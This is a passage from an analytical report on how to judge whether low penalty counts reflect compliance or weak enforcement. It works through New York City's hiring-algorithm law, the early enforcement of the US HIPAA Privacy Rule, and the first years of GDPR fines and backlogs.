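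The rate of problems among the 32 cannot be applied to other employers either. Problems would be rarer among firms without a published audit if most of them use no covered tool, and more common if many are ignoring the law. Nobody can tell which is true without knowing who is covered.

Sources disagree about whether the department could have looked further. *Null Compliance* says that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed but rarely used. The text of the law sets penalties and provides for proceedings, but neither authorizes nor forbids investigations on the department's own initiative. The department needs no special power to read published audits, but it would probably have to demand documents to find covered tools at firms that have published nothing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New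 York City* (2026) says that the commissioner has subpoena authority.

### The department's reply

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources kept it to a mainly complaint-driven approach. The first claim is weak because the department relied on a complaint line that lost most test calls and a review that may have missed 16 of 17 problems. The second is more persuasive because Mayuga had already told the Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration in office when the law passed had given it no new resources to fill that gap.

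According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to clarify how to complain, train staff, track complaints from arrival to outcome, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up ways of finding violations without complaints. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, although it may look at some of them.

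The accepted changes should improve complaint handling, but the rejected ones would have helped show how many violations never lead to a complaint. If the hotline now works and complaints remain rare, the department can rule out a faulty hotline as the reason, but it still won't know whether employers comply.

The department's capacity and priorities changed in 2026. Samuel Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner. WilmerHale, a law firm, reports that the mayor has expanded the department's budget and staff and that a new Research and Analytics Division will support complex investigations. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In a speech around the start of October, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).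 The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees, which could provide some of the missing information about their use.

A count of enforcement actions should therefore separate the periods before and after Levine's arrival. An empty record from 2024 is a poor guide to what the department will do now, because the department then had few resources and took an "education-first approach". Anyone updating the count should search the city's administrative tribunals as well as the courts, because the law allows proceedings in both.

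### Testing other laws that rely on complaints

The same checks work on any law whose enforcement starts with complaints. An investigator can begin with a known violation and write down what the victim would have seen. If a lawful decision would have looked the same, the number of complaints is almost no guide to the violation rate, and inspecting a random sample of firms is a better use of time than repairing the complaint line. If victims might notice something, testers can go through the process as ordinary users, including at some firms known to comply. Counting the disclosures they miss at those firms shows how often a search fails to find real ones. In the New York study, emails to employers turned up two audit reports that the students had missed.

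The next step is to send test complaints through every channel and record whether each one arrives, whether staff log it under the right law and whether anyone replies. Twelve calls were enough to expose a bad hotline, but if all 12 had arrived, the true loss rate could still have been as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level. It takes about 30 successful calls in a row to show that the line loses fewer than one complaint in ten.

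Finally, a second reviewer should read a random sample of the regulator's files, including those it closed without finding a problem. This reviewer shouldn't know the original decisions, and a third person should settle any disagreements. In New York no one settled them, which is why the 17 problems found there are still only potential. Agreement is reassuring only if the reviewers work independently, since two people using the same poor checklist will miss the same violations.

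A low number of complaints starts to be evidence of compliance when victims can recognise a violation, their complaints reach the regulator, and reviewers agree on what the files show. But many complaints don't guarantee penalties. In the early years of the US health privacy rules, the regulator received many complaints and issued no fines.

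## Finding cases settled without penalties: US health privacy rules

If a regulator has received complaints but issued no fines, the next step is to find out how many it resolved informally and why it closed the rest.

The US Privacy Rule, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996, limits how doctors, hospitals, pharmacies and health insurers may use and disclose patients' records. Most of them had to comply from 14 April 2003. The Office for Civil Rights, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), enforces the rule, and it relied on complaints from the start.

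A June 2006 Washington Post story, which also ran in the Lawrence Journal-World as *Medical privacy law nets no fines*, reported that the office had received 19,420 complaints and closed about 73% of them, but had imposed no civil fines on hospitals, doctors or insurers. It had also referred at least 309 possible crimes to the Justice Department, which had brought two cases, both against individuals. One defendant had used a cancer patient's details to get credit cards, and the other had sold an FBI agent's medical records.

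### How the office closed its cases

The Post described the closed cases as ones where the office had either found no violation or accepted a promise to fix the problem. That description leaves out the largest group. HHS later published its closures by reason for each year, and the figures from April 2003 to the end of 2005 add up as follows:

| How the office closed the case | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
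| At intake, without an investigation | 8,472 | 71% |
| Investigated, no violation found | 1,081 | 9% |
| Investigated, problem corrected | 2,455 | 20% |
| Total | 12,008 | 100% |

GAO's *Health Information* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, explains why the office set so many complaints aside. Of the 2,741 complaints the office closed in the first year, 971 described something the rule allows, 484 concerned an organisation the rule doesn't cover, 264 concerned events before the rule took effect, and 364 were incomplete. These complaints are poor evidence of either compliance or violations, since a patient or employee can lose privacy without anyone breaking this rule. Chavis (2007), in *Is There Bite to HIPAA’s Privacy Rule?*, describes a manager who told an employee's son that his father had lost his job over drugs. The rule did not apply because the employer was not a health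 care provider.

Early figures also overstate the share of complaints that fall outside a law, because those complaints are the quickest to close. Officials told GAO to expect this, and the share closed at intake fell from 78% in 2003 to 68% in 2005. Harder cases stay open longer, and about 5,000 complaints of all kinds were still open in June 2006.

The 2,455 corrected cases matter most for interpreting the lack of fines. The earlier examples relied on a guessed action rate, but here there is a count of cases. If each corrected case had carried even a 1-in-800 chance of a fine, the chance of seeing no fines at all would have been about 5%. The office was evidently either choosing not to fine organisations that corrected their problems or unable to do so.

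Some of the 2,455 cases may not have been violations. GAO notes that in the corrected cases it counted, the office obtained voluntary changes without issuing a formal finding. The categories also seem to have changed, since GAO counted 258 corrections in the rule's first twelve months, while HHS's later table already shows 260 by the end of 2003.

### Why corrections did not lead to fines

The statute partly explains the lack of penalties. According to HHS's *HIPAA Administrative Simplification* (2006), the regulation that sets out the penalty procedure, the statute capped civil fines at $100 per violation and $25,000 a year for repeated violations of the same requirement. HHS could not fine an organisation that did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that it was breaking the rule, or one that had reasonable cause and corrected the failure in time. Criminal conduct was also exempt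 from civil fines and was left to the Justice Department.

The office had also announced a policy of avoiding fines. In September 2003, five months after the rule took effect, its adviser Susan McAndrew told a conference that the office "doesn't expect to impose CMPs [civil money penalties] as a routine matter" and would reserve them for organisations that refused to cooperate, according to Health Information Compliance Alert's *Enforcement Update*. *One year later, mixed reviews for privacy rule* (Finkelstein, 2004) reports that the office often closed a case with little more than a phone call explaining the rule.

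Winston Wilkinson, who headed the office in 2006, defended this approach. California Healthline's *HHS Relying Upon Voluntary Compliance To Enforce HIPAA* quotes him as saying that voluntary compliance had been successful, so "there has not been a need to go out and look". A spokesperson said the office had conducted only a "handful" of compliance reviews, which are investigations that don't start from a complaint. Wilkinson's argument is circular, because the office could see how organisations behaved after a patient complained about them but could not know how the others behaved without looking.

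Wilkinson also said that the office had "challenges" with its resources for investigating complaints. This is a different explanation from having no need to look, since the office would not then have been short of staff to do it. McAndrew had expected about 40 full-time investigators by the end of 2003. If there were still 40 in 2004, they closed an average of about 120 complaints each that year, about 35 of them after an investigation. Limited capacity and a preference for informal resolution probably reinforced each other.

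Larry Fields, president of the American Academy of Family Physicians, applauded the department for avoiding a heavy hand, and the American Hospital Association said that hospitals had gained a chance to understand their obligations. But Janlori Goldman, founder of the Health Privacy Project, said the law was close to becoming "essentially meaningless". Relias Media's *Compliance with HIPPA privacy regulation is dropping* reports that privacy advocates wanted the office to copy the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, which pick prominent cases to send a message to an industry. The consultant Chris Apgar said health care providers were asking why they should worry. Doctors and hospitals would have paid the fines, and consultants sell advice on avoiding them, so their opinions are weaker evidence than the closure figures.

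### What self-ratings can show

The critics' main evidence that compliance was slipping was a survey by the American Health Information Management Association. It covered 1,117 hospitals and health systems, according to Nextgov's *Privacy compliance has declined* (2006). The share that rated themselves more than 85% compliant with the Privacy Rule fell from 91% in 2005 to 85% in 2006.

AHIMA called the six-point drop "not a significant change". With more than a thousand respondents each year, a drop that size would be too large to be due to chance if the samples were random, but different hospitals may have answered each time. The share reporting full compliance stayed at around 40%, according to eWeek's *HIPAA Compliance Drops, Patient Concerns Grow*. Respondents mostly blamed a lack of resources and falling support from managers, not the absence of fines.

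A rating of "85% compliant" has no agreed meaning. A hospital might follow every procedure but one and still leak thousands of records because of that one failure. The people who answer compliance surveys are often responsible for compliance, so they have a reason to rate it highly, though they may also want a bigger budget and so have a reason to report trouble. AHIMA's Dan Rode said privacy officers were using recent data losses to press their managers for resources.

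Another industry survey shows that self-ratings can be far from the facts. AuntMinnie's *HIPAA security still problematic* reports that the consulting firm Phoenix Health Systems and an association of health technology professionals surveyed 178 providers in the summer of 2006. About 78% said they complied with the Privacy Rule, but none could show that it met every key provision, and 52% had had a privacy breach in the previous six months.

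An admission of non-compliance is more believable than a claim of compliance, because few organisations would falsely say they were breaking the law. In the June 2005 round of the same survey, 18% of providers admitted they did not yet comply, two years after the deadline. Respondents volunteered by email, so the figure does not apply to all providers, but it is a reasonable minimum for those who answered. AuntMinnie's *HIPAA compliance efforts wilt in summer survey* reports that respondents also listed the lack of expected legal consequences among the two most common obstacles. This is direct evidence that deterrence was weak in at least part of the industry, although the lawyer Kevin Paul told Chavis that his clients did worry about fines.

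### What later evidence showed

HHS (2008) announced the first settlement in July 2008. Providence Health & Services, based in Seattle, would pay $100,000 and submit compliance reports for three years. Tapes, disks and laptops with the unencrypted records of more than 386,000 patients had disappeared between September 2005 and March 2006. The violations had therefore already happened when the Post counted no fines, and the case took more than two years to finish. HHS received over 30 complaints about the thefts, but only after Providence told its patients, as state laws required.

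HHS said the settlement made a civil penalty unnecessary. Its Office for Civil Rights still classes such agreements as informal in its *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* for 2024. But a published agreement that names an organisation and binds it for three years is a formal step and belongs in a count of enforcement actions. Anyone counting only civil penalties would have found none until February 2011.

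By then Congress had changed the penalties through the HITECH Act, which took effect in February 2009 and created four tiers based on how culpable the violator was. According to the HIPAA Journal, the act also raised the yearly maximum for violations of the same provision to $1.5 million. HHS used the new amounts when it fined Cignet Health, a Maryland company, $4.3 million. Hunton Privacy Blog's *HHS Fines Cignet Health $4.3 Million for Violation of HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2011) reports that $1.3 million was for denying patients their records and $3 million was for failing to cooperate with the investigation. Under the old cap, maximum fines for violating a single requirement would have taken 52 years to reach $1.3 million.

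The larger part of the Cignet fine fits what McAndrew said in 2003, that penalties were for organisations that would not cooperate. This makes it more likely that informal resolution was a real policy in the early years, rather than an excuse officials made up after critics noticed that there had been no penalties.

The HITECH Act required organisations to report breaches that occurred from 23 September 2009, and these reports also showed how much complaints had missed. Providers had not previously had to report their own violations, and in McKnight's the consultant Abner Weintraub called this a "tremendous loophole". By the end of 2010, organisations had reported more than 250 large breaches and 30,500 smaller ones, according to Relias Media's *HHS reports complaints and breaches to Congress*. That is about 2,000 a month, compared with an average of about 600 complaints a month since 2003.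 Most of the small breaches affected one person, often through a misdirected letter or fax, and not every breach is a violation.

The office then commissioned its first audits that did not depend on complaints. Rinker (2013), in *HIPAA Privacy, Security and Breach Notification Audits*, reports that the accounting firm KPMG audited 115 organisations in 2011 and 2012. Only 13 had no findings or observations, including 2 of the 61 health care providers. Auditors tested 59 providers against the Security Rule, which protects electronic records, and found at least one problem at 58.

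The audits cannot be used to estimate the violation rate in 2006. They took place years later, the office chose organisations to cover a range of types and sizes, and a single minor observation was enough to deny an organisation a clean result. Security accounted for 60% of the findings and observations, and until 2009 a different part of HHS enforced the Security Rule. The share of organisations without findings may also be too high, because some had little to test. For example, eight of the 47 health plans said only one privacy procedure applied to them.

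The most common cause of problems, behind 30% of the 980 findings and observations, was that the organisation did not know about the requirement, so the threat of a fine could not have deterred it. Auditors also found newly written policies that staff had never put into practice, and some deliberate misrepresentation, so checking documents alone would have missed some of the problems.

None of the audits led to a penalty or settlement, according to TeachPrivacy. A count of the programme's enforcement actions would have been zero, although 102 of the 115 organisations had problems.

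### What a reader could have concluded in June 2006

Much of the evidence was already public. GAO had published its breakdown of closures in 2004, McAndrew had described the penalty policy in 2003, and the statute set the limits on fines. *Feds receive thousands of HIPAA privacy complaints* cites a July 2004 summary in which the office gave reasons for its closures. The evidence took some work to find because HHS did not open its web page of enforcement statistics until 2007, as *HHS launches web site on HIPAA privacy compliance* reports.

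| Explanation for the lack of fines | Supported in June 2006? | Effect of later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Informal resolution | Yes, for cases the office investigated | The Cignet fine fits the stated policy |
| Too little time | Only for open cases | Providence was one such case |
| Compliance for other reasons | Not as a full explanation, since the office had corrected problems | Few audited providers had no problems |
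| Deterrence | Doubtful, given the 2005 survey | Many audited organisations did not know the requirements |
| Capacity limit | Partly, on Wilkinson's own account | The office still lacked money for audits in 2024 |
| Undetected violations | Plausible but unmeasured | Breach reports and audits revealed many more problems |

Informal resolution explained why the violations the office found did not lead to fines, but it did not show how many the office had missed. Wilkinson could point to thousands of corrected cases, and his critics could reply that nobody had checked the organisations that patients had not complained about. A reader in 2006 could therefore tell that the regulator was active, but not whether most providers obeyed the rule.

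The number of corrections alone could not settle that either. There were 2,455 in almost three years, which is small compared with the number of doctors, hospitals, pharmacies and insurers in the United States. But as with New York's hiring law, a low count may only mean that few people noticed a violation.

### What to ask the regulator for

The same check works for any regulator that says it prefers advice to fines. Such a regulator should be able to produce four sets of figures.

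The total number of closed cases is of little use until it is split into cases outside the law, cases with no violation and cases corrected. The number and age of open cases should be reported with it, because the most serious cases often take longest. Comparisons between years also depend on which cases count as corrected. In 2024, nine complaint investigations ended in a payment and 663 in corrective action, a payment rate of about 1.4%. At that rate, the 2,455 early corrections would have produced about 33 payments, so having no payments would look extraordinary. But in 2024 the office also settled 9,392 complaints with advice before any investigation, much like the phone calls of 2004. Including those cuts the rate to 0.09% and the expected number of payments to about two, which raises the chance of having none to 11%.

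A company's promise to correct a problem doesn't show that it did so. HHS OIG's *OCR Should Strengthen Its Oversight of Covered Entities’ Compliance* (2015) reviewed the work of HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR). The office lacked complete documentation of corrections in 24% of the cases where it had requested them, according to AAPC's *Patient Privacy*. Following up on a sample of closed cases a year later, with a visit or a request for documents, would show how many corrections lasted.

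If advice works, organisations that have corrected a problem should rarely repeat it. Goldman complained in 2007 that HHS had published no data on repeat violations or on how serious violations were. Even years later, the office could not easily have produced data on repeat violations, because some of its staff rarely or never checked whether an organisation had been investigated before, and its case-tracking system made checking difficult. A low count of repeat offenders is therefore reassuring only if the regulator checks for earlier investigations.

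The office had referred 309 possible crimes to the Justice Department by June 2006 and, according to HHS, more than 401 by May 2007. Chavis reports that prosecutors had filed three HIPAA cases by early 2007. The statute's scope may explain part of the gap, since the Justice Department had issued an opinion that it applied mainly to health organisations and only to some of the individuals who work for them. Without knowing why prosecutors refused each case, an outsider cannot tell whether the referrals were weak, the law was too narrow or the prosecutors had other priorities.

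## Judging whether the regulator could act: the first years of the GDPR

Regulators often blame a lack of resources for taking few enforcement actions, as the head of the US health privacy office partly did in 2006. Outsiders can check this by comparing the work a law creates with the staff, money, expertise and procedures the regulator has to do it.

Suppose a privacy regulator has 100 investigators who each spend 1,500 hours a year on cases, or 150,000 hours in total. It must look into every complaint, and the average complaint takes ten hours. If 10,000 people complain, the regulator has 50,000 hours left, enough for 25 large investigations of 2,000 hours each. If 15,000 people complain, it has none left. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a rise in complaints can stop a regulator from pursuing large companies even if it loses no staff.

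The GDPR is a good test because about 30 countries have applied the same law since 25 May 2018, with very different results. National regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its annual turnover, whichever is higher. *The GDPR* (Hilliard, 2020) reports that in the first year people lodged more than 144,000 complaints and organisations reported more than 89,000 data breaches.

### Fines in the first two years

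By the GDPR's first anniversary, regulators had issued about €56 million in fines, according to Nieman Lab (2019), which used data the employment law firm Ius Laboris had collected from 25 of the 28 countries then in the EU. France's €50 million fine on Google made up nearly 90% of that. Germany had issued 75 fines totaling €449,000, an average of about €6,000, and Denmark had issued none.

By January 2020, total GDPR fines had reached €114 million, according to a survey by the law firm DLA Piper, reported in Insurance Journal. Ross McKean, a partner at the firm, called this low compared with the maximum fines and said it showed that enforcement was still in its early days.

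The number of fines grew faster than the total suggests. Hilliard searched for every fine up to 31 March 2020 and found 311.

| Period | Fines | Fines per month | Median fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May to December 2018 | 25 | 3.5 | €3,200 |
| 2019 | 193 | 16 | €11,380 |
| January to March 2020 | 93 | 31 | €6,670 |

Other counts differ. CSIS's *3 Years Later* (2021), an analysis from a US think tank, gives 16 fines for 2018 instead of 25. Daigle and Khan put the total value at over $500 million by March 2020, about four times DLA Piper's January figure of $126.5 million. The difference probably comes from two fines that Britain's regulator had announced but not yet imposed, £183.4 million on British Airways and £99 million on Marriott. Adding them to DLA Piper's total gives about $495 million. Both companies later appear in CSIS's list of the largest fines of 2020, British Airways at about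 a tenth of the announced sum and Marriott at less than a fifth. Counting announced fines as imposed ones can therefore overstate a young law's enforcement record several times over.

Hilliard gives two reasons for the slow start. Some countries had not yet passed the national legislation that accompanies the GDPR, which made it hard for their regulators to impose fines. Others chose to educate or warn companies first. The missing laws limited regulators' capacity in a way that more staff would not fix, and warning companies first is a form of informal resolution.

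### "Too early" or "toothless"

In August 2018 IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asked why there had not yet been a wave of fines. The British regulator said it was "too early to speculate", and its French and Swedish counterparts could not say when decisions would come. Marit Hansen, who headed the regulator in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, explained what happens to a simple, well-prepared complaint. The regulator asks the company for its side, which takes about a month. If the company doesn't reply, a reminder takes another month, and lawyers often ask for more time. The regulator then drafts an assessment, gives the company about a month to comment, and has to make sure its order will hold up in court. Hansen thought a first fine within six months would be quick and most cases would take longer.

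Consumer groups mostly agreed at that point. A spokesperson for BEUC, the European consumer organisation, said it was too soon to tell. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the law firm Linklaters responded to criticism that the law was toothless by pointing out that large cases take longer, companies have a right to defend themselves, and the pandemic was slowing procedures.

Critics' arguments became more specific over time. In *Data Protection Day* (2025), the Austrian privacy group noyb calculated that on average only 1.3% of cases before national regulators between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Its founder, Max Schrems, said the regulators had all the means they needed but lacked the motivation to use them. He was therefore rejecting both limited capacity and lack of time as explanations. noyb brings many of the complaints that regulators decide, so it has an interest in faster and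 harsher decisions, but it also knows from experience how regulators handle complaints.

In 2019 both sides could explain the small number of fines, but they expected different outcomes. If regulators only needed time, large fines would follow as cases finished. If regulators could not or would not act, complaints would pile up and fines would remain rare.

### One lead authority for each multinational

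The largest companies were the hardest to fine, partly because of the GDPR's "one-stop shop" for companies that operate across borders. The regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment becomes the lead authority and handles the case for the whole EU. Facebook, Twitter, Google and Apple all had their main establishment in Ireland, according to CSIS, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) became responsible for overseeing much of the world's online advertising. Amazon's lead authority is in Luxembourg.

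Someone in Vienna can complain about Facebook to the Austrian regulator, which passes the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, which can object. If the regulators cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) makes a binding decision, and the DPC then issues a final decision that follows it.

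Each step can add months. The GDPR set no fixed deadline for the draft decision, and according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, differences between national procedures made the system less effective. Johannes Caspar, then Hamburg's data protection commissioner, blamed the one-stop shop for long delays and breakdowns in communication. A study by the digital rights group Access Now (2022) found that cross-border complaints were much harder to lodge than national ones, so the procedure may also have kept some violations from reaching the regulator.

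France's early fine on Google did not go through this route. The French regulator decided the case itself because Google's Irish office did not then make the relevant decisions about users' data. The case's length, just under eight months, is therefore a poor guide to how long a cross-border case should take.

According to CSIS, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had a large backlog in 2021 because it had too few staff and too little money, and other European regulators rejected its argument that big companies needed more time. Its only major fines by then were €450,000 on Twitter and €225 million on WhatsApp. In May 2021 the European Parliament voted for a resolution seeking legal action against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR.

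A later fine shows how long an Irish case could take. On 21 September 2026 the DPC fined Google €403 million over its handling of users' location data. The violations it found took place between May 2018 and February 2020, according to Duball's *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*. Telecompaper's *Google fined EUR 403 million for EU privacy violations* reports that the DPC opened the investigation in February 2020 after complaints from consumer groups. The case therefore took more than six and a half years, nearly five times the 500 days that one British lawyer had allowed for a fine. A search for Irish fines on Google in 2019 would have found none, although the violations were already taking place.

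### What the new procedural rules change

The EU has responded with Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to cross-border cases that regulators open or people lodge after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*. The text, European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), sets these limits:

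| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The regulator that receives a complaint passes it to the presumed lead authority | 6 weeks |
| That authority confirms that it is in charge, or refers the question to the EDPB | 6 weeks |
| The lead authority sends the others a summary of the key issues | 3 months after confirming |
| The lead authority submits a draft decision | 15 months after confirming, plus up to 12 in exceptional cases |
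| The same step in a simple case | 12 months after confirming |

A missed deadline does not invalidate a decision, so a company cannot use it to escape a fine. However, courts must take missed deadlines into account when a complainant argues that the regulator has failed to handle the case. If the lead authority misses an extended deadline, another regulator that has warned of an urgent need to act can impose temporary measures in its own country. Even so, the digital rights group EDRi argued in *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025) that the final text may entrench old problems.

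The rules also allow "early resolution". If a complaint concerns a person's own rights, such as seeing or deleting their data, and the regulator has evidence that the violation has ended, it can close the complaint unless the complainant objects within four weeks. This should shorten queues, but it also means some violations will be resolved informally. The lead authority records such a closure as a final decision, so a rise in final decisions could come from settled complaints rather than penalties.

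Article 34 may be the most useful change for anyone studying enforcement. It requires the EDPB to publish yearly figures for cross-border cases, including how many began and ended, how many complaints regulators rejected, how long finished cases took on average, and how many fines they imposed. It does not require counts of reprimands, bans or early resolutions, so these figures will still not be enough to calculate the full action rate.

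### Appeals and unpaid fines

Companies can challenge a fine in court, and big companies usually have more lawyers than the regulator. CSIS cites a Wall Street Journal report of 15 appeals in the six months to March 2021. In one of them, a Berlin court overturned a fine on the property company Deutsche Wohnen because the regulator had not identified an employee responsible for the violation.

Appeals can take years. Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, and a court upheld the fine in March 2025. The company was reportedly considering a further appeal (DLA Piper, *GDPR fines and data breach survey*, 2026). Companies can also challenge the EDPB's binding decisions. The EDPB (2026) lists seven pending challenges by Meta, WhatsApp and TikTok to its decisions of 2022 and 2023. WhatsApp also challenged a 2021 decision, and the EU's highest court did not rule on an appeal about whether that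 challenge was admissible until February 2026.

In Ireland a fine is not payable until a court confirms it. By September 2026 the DPC had levied about €4.5 billion in fines but collected barely €20 million, or 0.4%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Google challenged its €403 million fine in court that November (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026).

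A fine under appeal is still an enforcement action and dates from the regulator's decision. The amount paid is a useful separate figure, because a regulator that has to defend every large fine for years has fewer lawyers for the next case.

### Comparing national regulators

Because the GDPR applies in every EU country, differences between countries can show how much depends on the regulator. The share of cases ending in a fine between 2018 and 2023 ranged from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands. It was 4.19% in Bulgaria, 2.65% in Greece, 0.26% in Ireland and 0.10% in France. Slovak companies are unlikely to break the law over 200 times as often as Dutch ones, so most of this gap probably comes from how regulators work and how they count cases.

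Single-year figures show how much the unit matters:

| Country and year | Cases | Fines or sanctions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2022 | 15,128 complaints received | 378 | 2.5% |
| Ireland, 2023 | 11,147 cases resolved | 19 | 0.2% |
| Croatia, 2023 | 544 inspections and other supervisory activities | 28 | 5.1% |

The Spanish figures come from noyb, the Irish ones from Euronews (2024) and the Croatian ones from DataGuidance. Croatia's share looks best partly because it is a share of inspections, which the regulator chooses, rather than of complaints.

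The value of fines gives the opposite ranking. By noyb's yearly averages, Ireland imposed about €2.86 billion between 2018 and 2023, two-thirds of the €4.29 billion that all EU regulators imposed. By January 2026 its total was €4.04 billion, against €1.1 billion for France and €747 million for Luxembourg, according to DLA Piper. Ireland had also issued eight of the ten largest fines. It issued four fines in 2025, and Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance* puts their total at nearly €531 million, including €530 million against TikTok. A regulator that spends its time on a few very large cases will have a low fine rate and a high total.

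The Dutch regulator's budget rose by 62% in four years without a significant rise in fines. In 2023 it spent almost €37 million and imposed €1.98 million in fines. noyb treats this as evidence that money was not the problem. These figures weaken the argument that more money brings more fines, but a regulator's goal is not to raise money from fines. The Dutch regulator's staff also have to process data breach reports, and the Netherlands was among the three countries reporting the most breaches in DLA Piper's survey of January 2020.

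### What the 1.3% does not count

noyb's figure divides fines by cases, and a case can be a complaint or an investigation that the regulator started itself. The figure is therefore not the action rate, which counts only detected violations.

Many complaints do not involve a violation. In the early US health privacy figures, only 20% of closed cases ended in a correction. If the same share of GDPR cases involved a violation, 1.3% of all cases would equal 6.5% of cases with violations. Nobody has measured this share for the GDPR, so the 6.5% only illustrates how much the result depends on that share.

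The figure also counts only fines, although regulators can issue reprimands, order changes and ban an organisation from processing data. By August 2018 Schleswig-Holstein's regulator had used the GDPR to ban webcam streams that showed identifiable people on beaches and in harbours. Noyb's calculation would count this enforcement action as a case without a fine. It would also count the 3,218 Irish cases that ended amicably in 2023 this way. Regulators have not always agreed on when to use which power, and in September 2026 the EDPB adopted guidelines on how fines relate to the other measures.

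Unfinished cases also lower the rate. Suppose cases arrived evenly over the five and a half years and every case that ended in a fine took three years. Only cases from the first two and a half years would have had time to end in a fine, so the eventual rate would be a little under 3% rather than 1.3%. Even under this generous assumption, allowing for delay only about doubles the rate, so delay can't explain why it is in single digits.

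It is also unclear what "on average" means. If 1.3% is the average of the national rates, Cyprus counts as much as France, and the rate for all cases together could be quite different. PPC Land's *GDPR enforcement data shows low fine rates across European authorities* traces the numbers to a report the EDPB adopted in December 2023.

noyb compares the Spanish fines with the 3.7 million speeding tickets that Spain issued in 2022. The comparison is weak because cameras detect speeding automatically and nobody knows how many speeding drivers escaped. noyb's better point is that some privacy violations are nearly as simple. A company either answered a request for someone's data or it didn't, and a regulator could handle thousands of such complaints in a standard way. A shortage of expert staff explains a slow investigation of Google much better than it explains a failure to act on an unanswered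 letter.

### What happened next

Fines grew enormously after the first two years, though the totals below come from different counts:

| Date | Total fines since May 2018 |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | €56 million |
| January 2020 | €114 million |
| End of 2023 | €4.29 billion |
| January 2026 | €7.1 billion |

DLA Piper, which supplied the totals for 2020 and 2026, warns that some regulators keep their fines confidential, that courts have reduced or cancelled some fines, and that the French figures include some fines under other privacy rules. The EDPB puts the fines for 2025 alone at €1.15 billion, before Ireland fined Google in 2026.

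By January 2020, regulators had demanded only 1.6% of the money they would demand by January 2026. The lawyers and regulators who said it was too early to judge were right that the lack of major decisions in 2018 and 2019 showed little about the years ahead. McKean also correctly predicted more multi-million fines.

Time alone does not explain the Irish record. If a regulator takes seven years per case because it is short of staff or reluctant to act, judging it by its own typical case length means waiting seven years and still not finding it slow. It is better to compare its pace with an outside standard, such as the 15 months that EU lawmakers have now set for a draft decision, or the pace of other regulators with similar cases.

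noyb's reading also did only partly well. Regulators did eventually fine the largest companies, and nine of the ten largest fines were against big technology firms. But noyb attributes €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion up to 2023 to its own litigation. In its two biggest cases, both against Meta, the DPC imposed almost €1.6 billion only after the dispute had gone to the EDPB. noyb says that little remains of Ireland's total without them, which is an exaggeration, since about €1.25 billion is left. Still, these cases are better evidence about the DPC's willingness than the 1.3%. By the time a dispute reaches the EDPB, the lead authority has already investigated and written a draft, so a shortage of investigators can't explain why it needed a push. The DPC may simply have read the law differently. It even sued the EDPB over its powers in three related decisions, and the court ruled in January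 2025.

The EDPB issued no binding decisions in 2025, for the second year running, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. The EDPB takes this as a sign that regulators are reaching consensus. It could also mean that lead authorities are proposing fewer contentious decisions, or that other regulators have become less willing to object. The number of objections each year would help distinguish between these explanations.

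### Signs of a capacity limit

A growing backlog is the most obvious sign that a regulator could not keep up. Measuring it requires the number of cases received each year minus the number closed, and the age of the open cases. Euronews reports that the DPC received 9,370 complaints in 2022 and resolved 3,133 cases, then received 11,200 in 2023 and resolved 11,147. Taken literally, the backlog grew by more than 6,000 in the first year and barely grew in the second. But the 3,133 is close to the 3,218 amicable resolutions of 2023, so the two yearly totals probably count different things. If so, the apparent recovery did not happen. Backlogs can also shrink for bad reasons, such as when a regulator dismisses complaints quickly or people stop complaining because nobody answers.

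The average length of a regulator's finished cases can rise even when the regulator is working no slower. Suppose a new regulator opens the same number of cases every year, half of which take one year and half four. For its first four years it finishes only the short cases, so the average is one year. After that it also finishes the long ones, and the average jumps to two and a half years. The yearly averages that Article 34 requires will have this flaw. A better measure is the share of cases opened in a given year that are still open after one, two and three years. Longer cases may still have causes other than a lack of staff, such as more complex technology or companies that contest every step.

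If a regulator has reached its limit, more staff will produce more fines but more complaints will not, so its resources should predict fines better than its complaints do. The number of fines is a better measure than their value, because with about 30 regulators a few big cases can distort the comparison, and the value mostly reflects where technology companies have their European headquarters. Governments may also give more money to regulators that are already active, in which case the fines lead to the larger budget. Following each regulator over time, and comparing its budget with its fines two or three years later, avoids some of these problems. Even then, extra money can go to other duties, such as handling data breach reports, which averaged 443 a day across Europe in the year to January 2026, 22% more than the year before.

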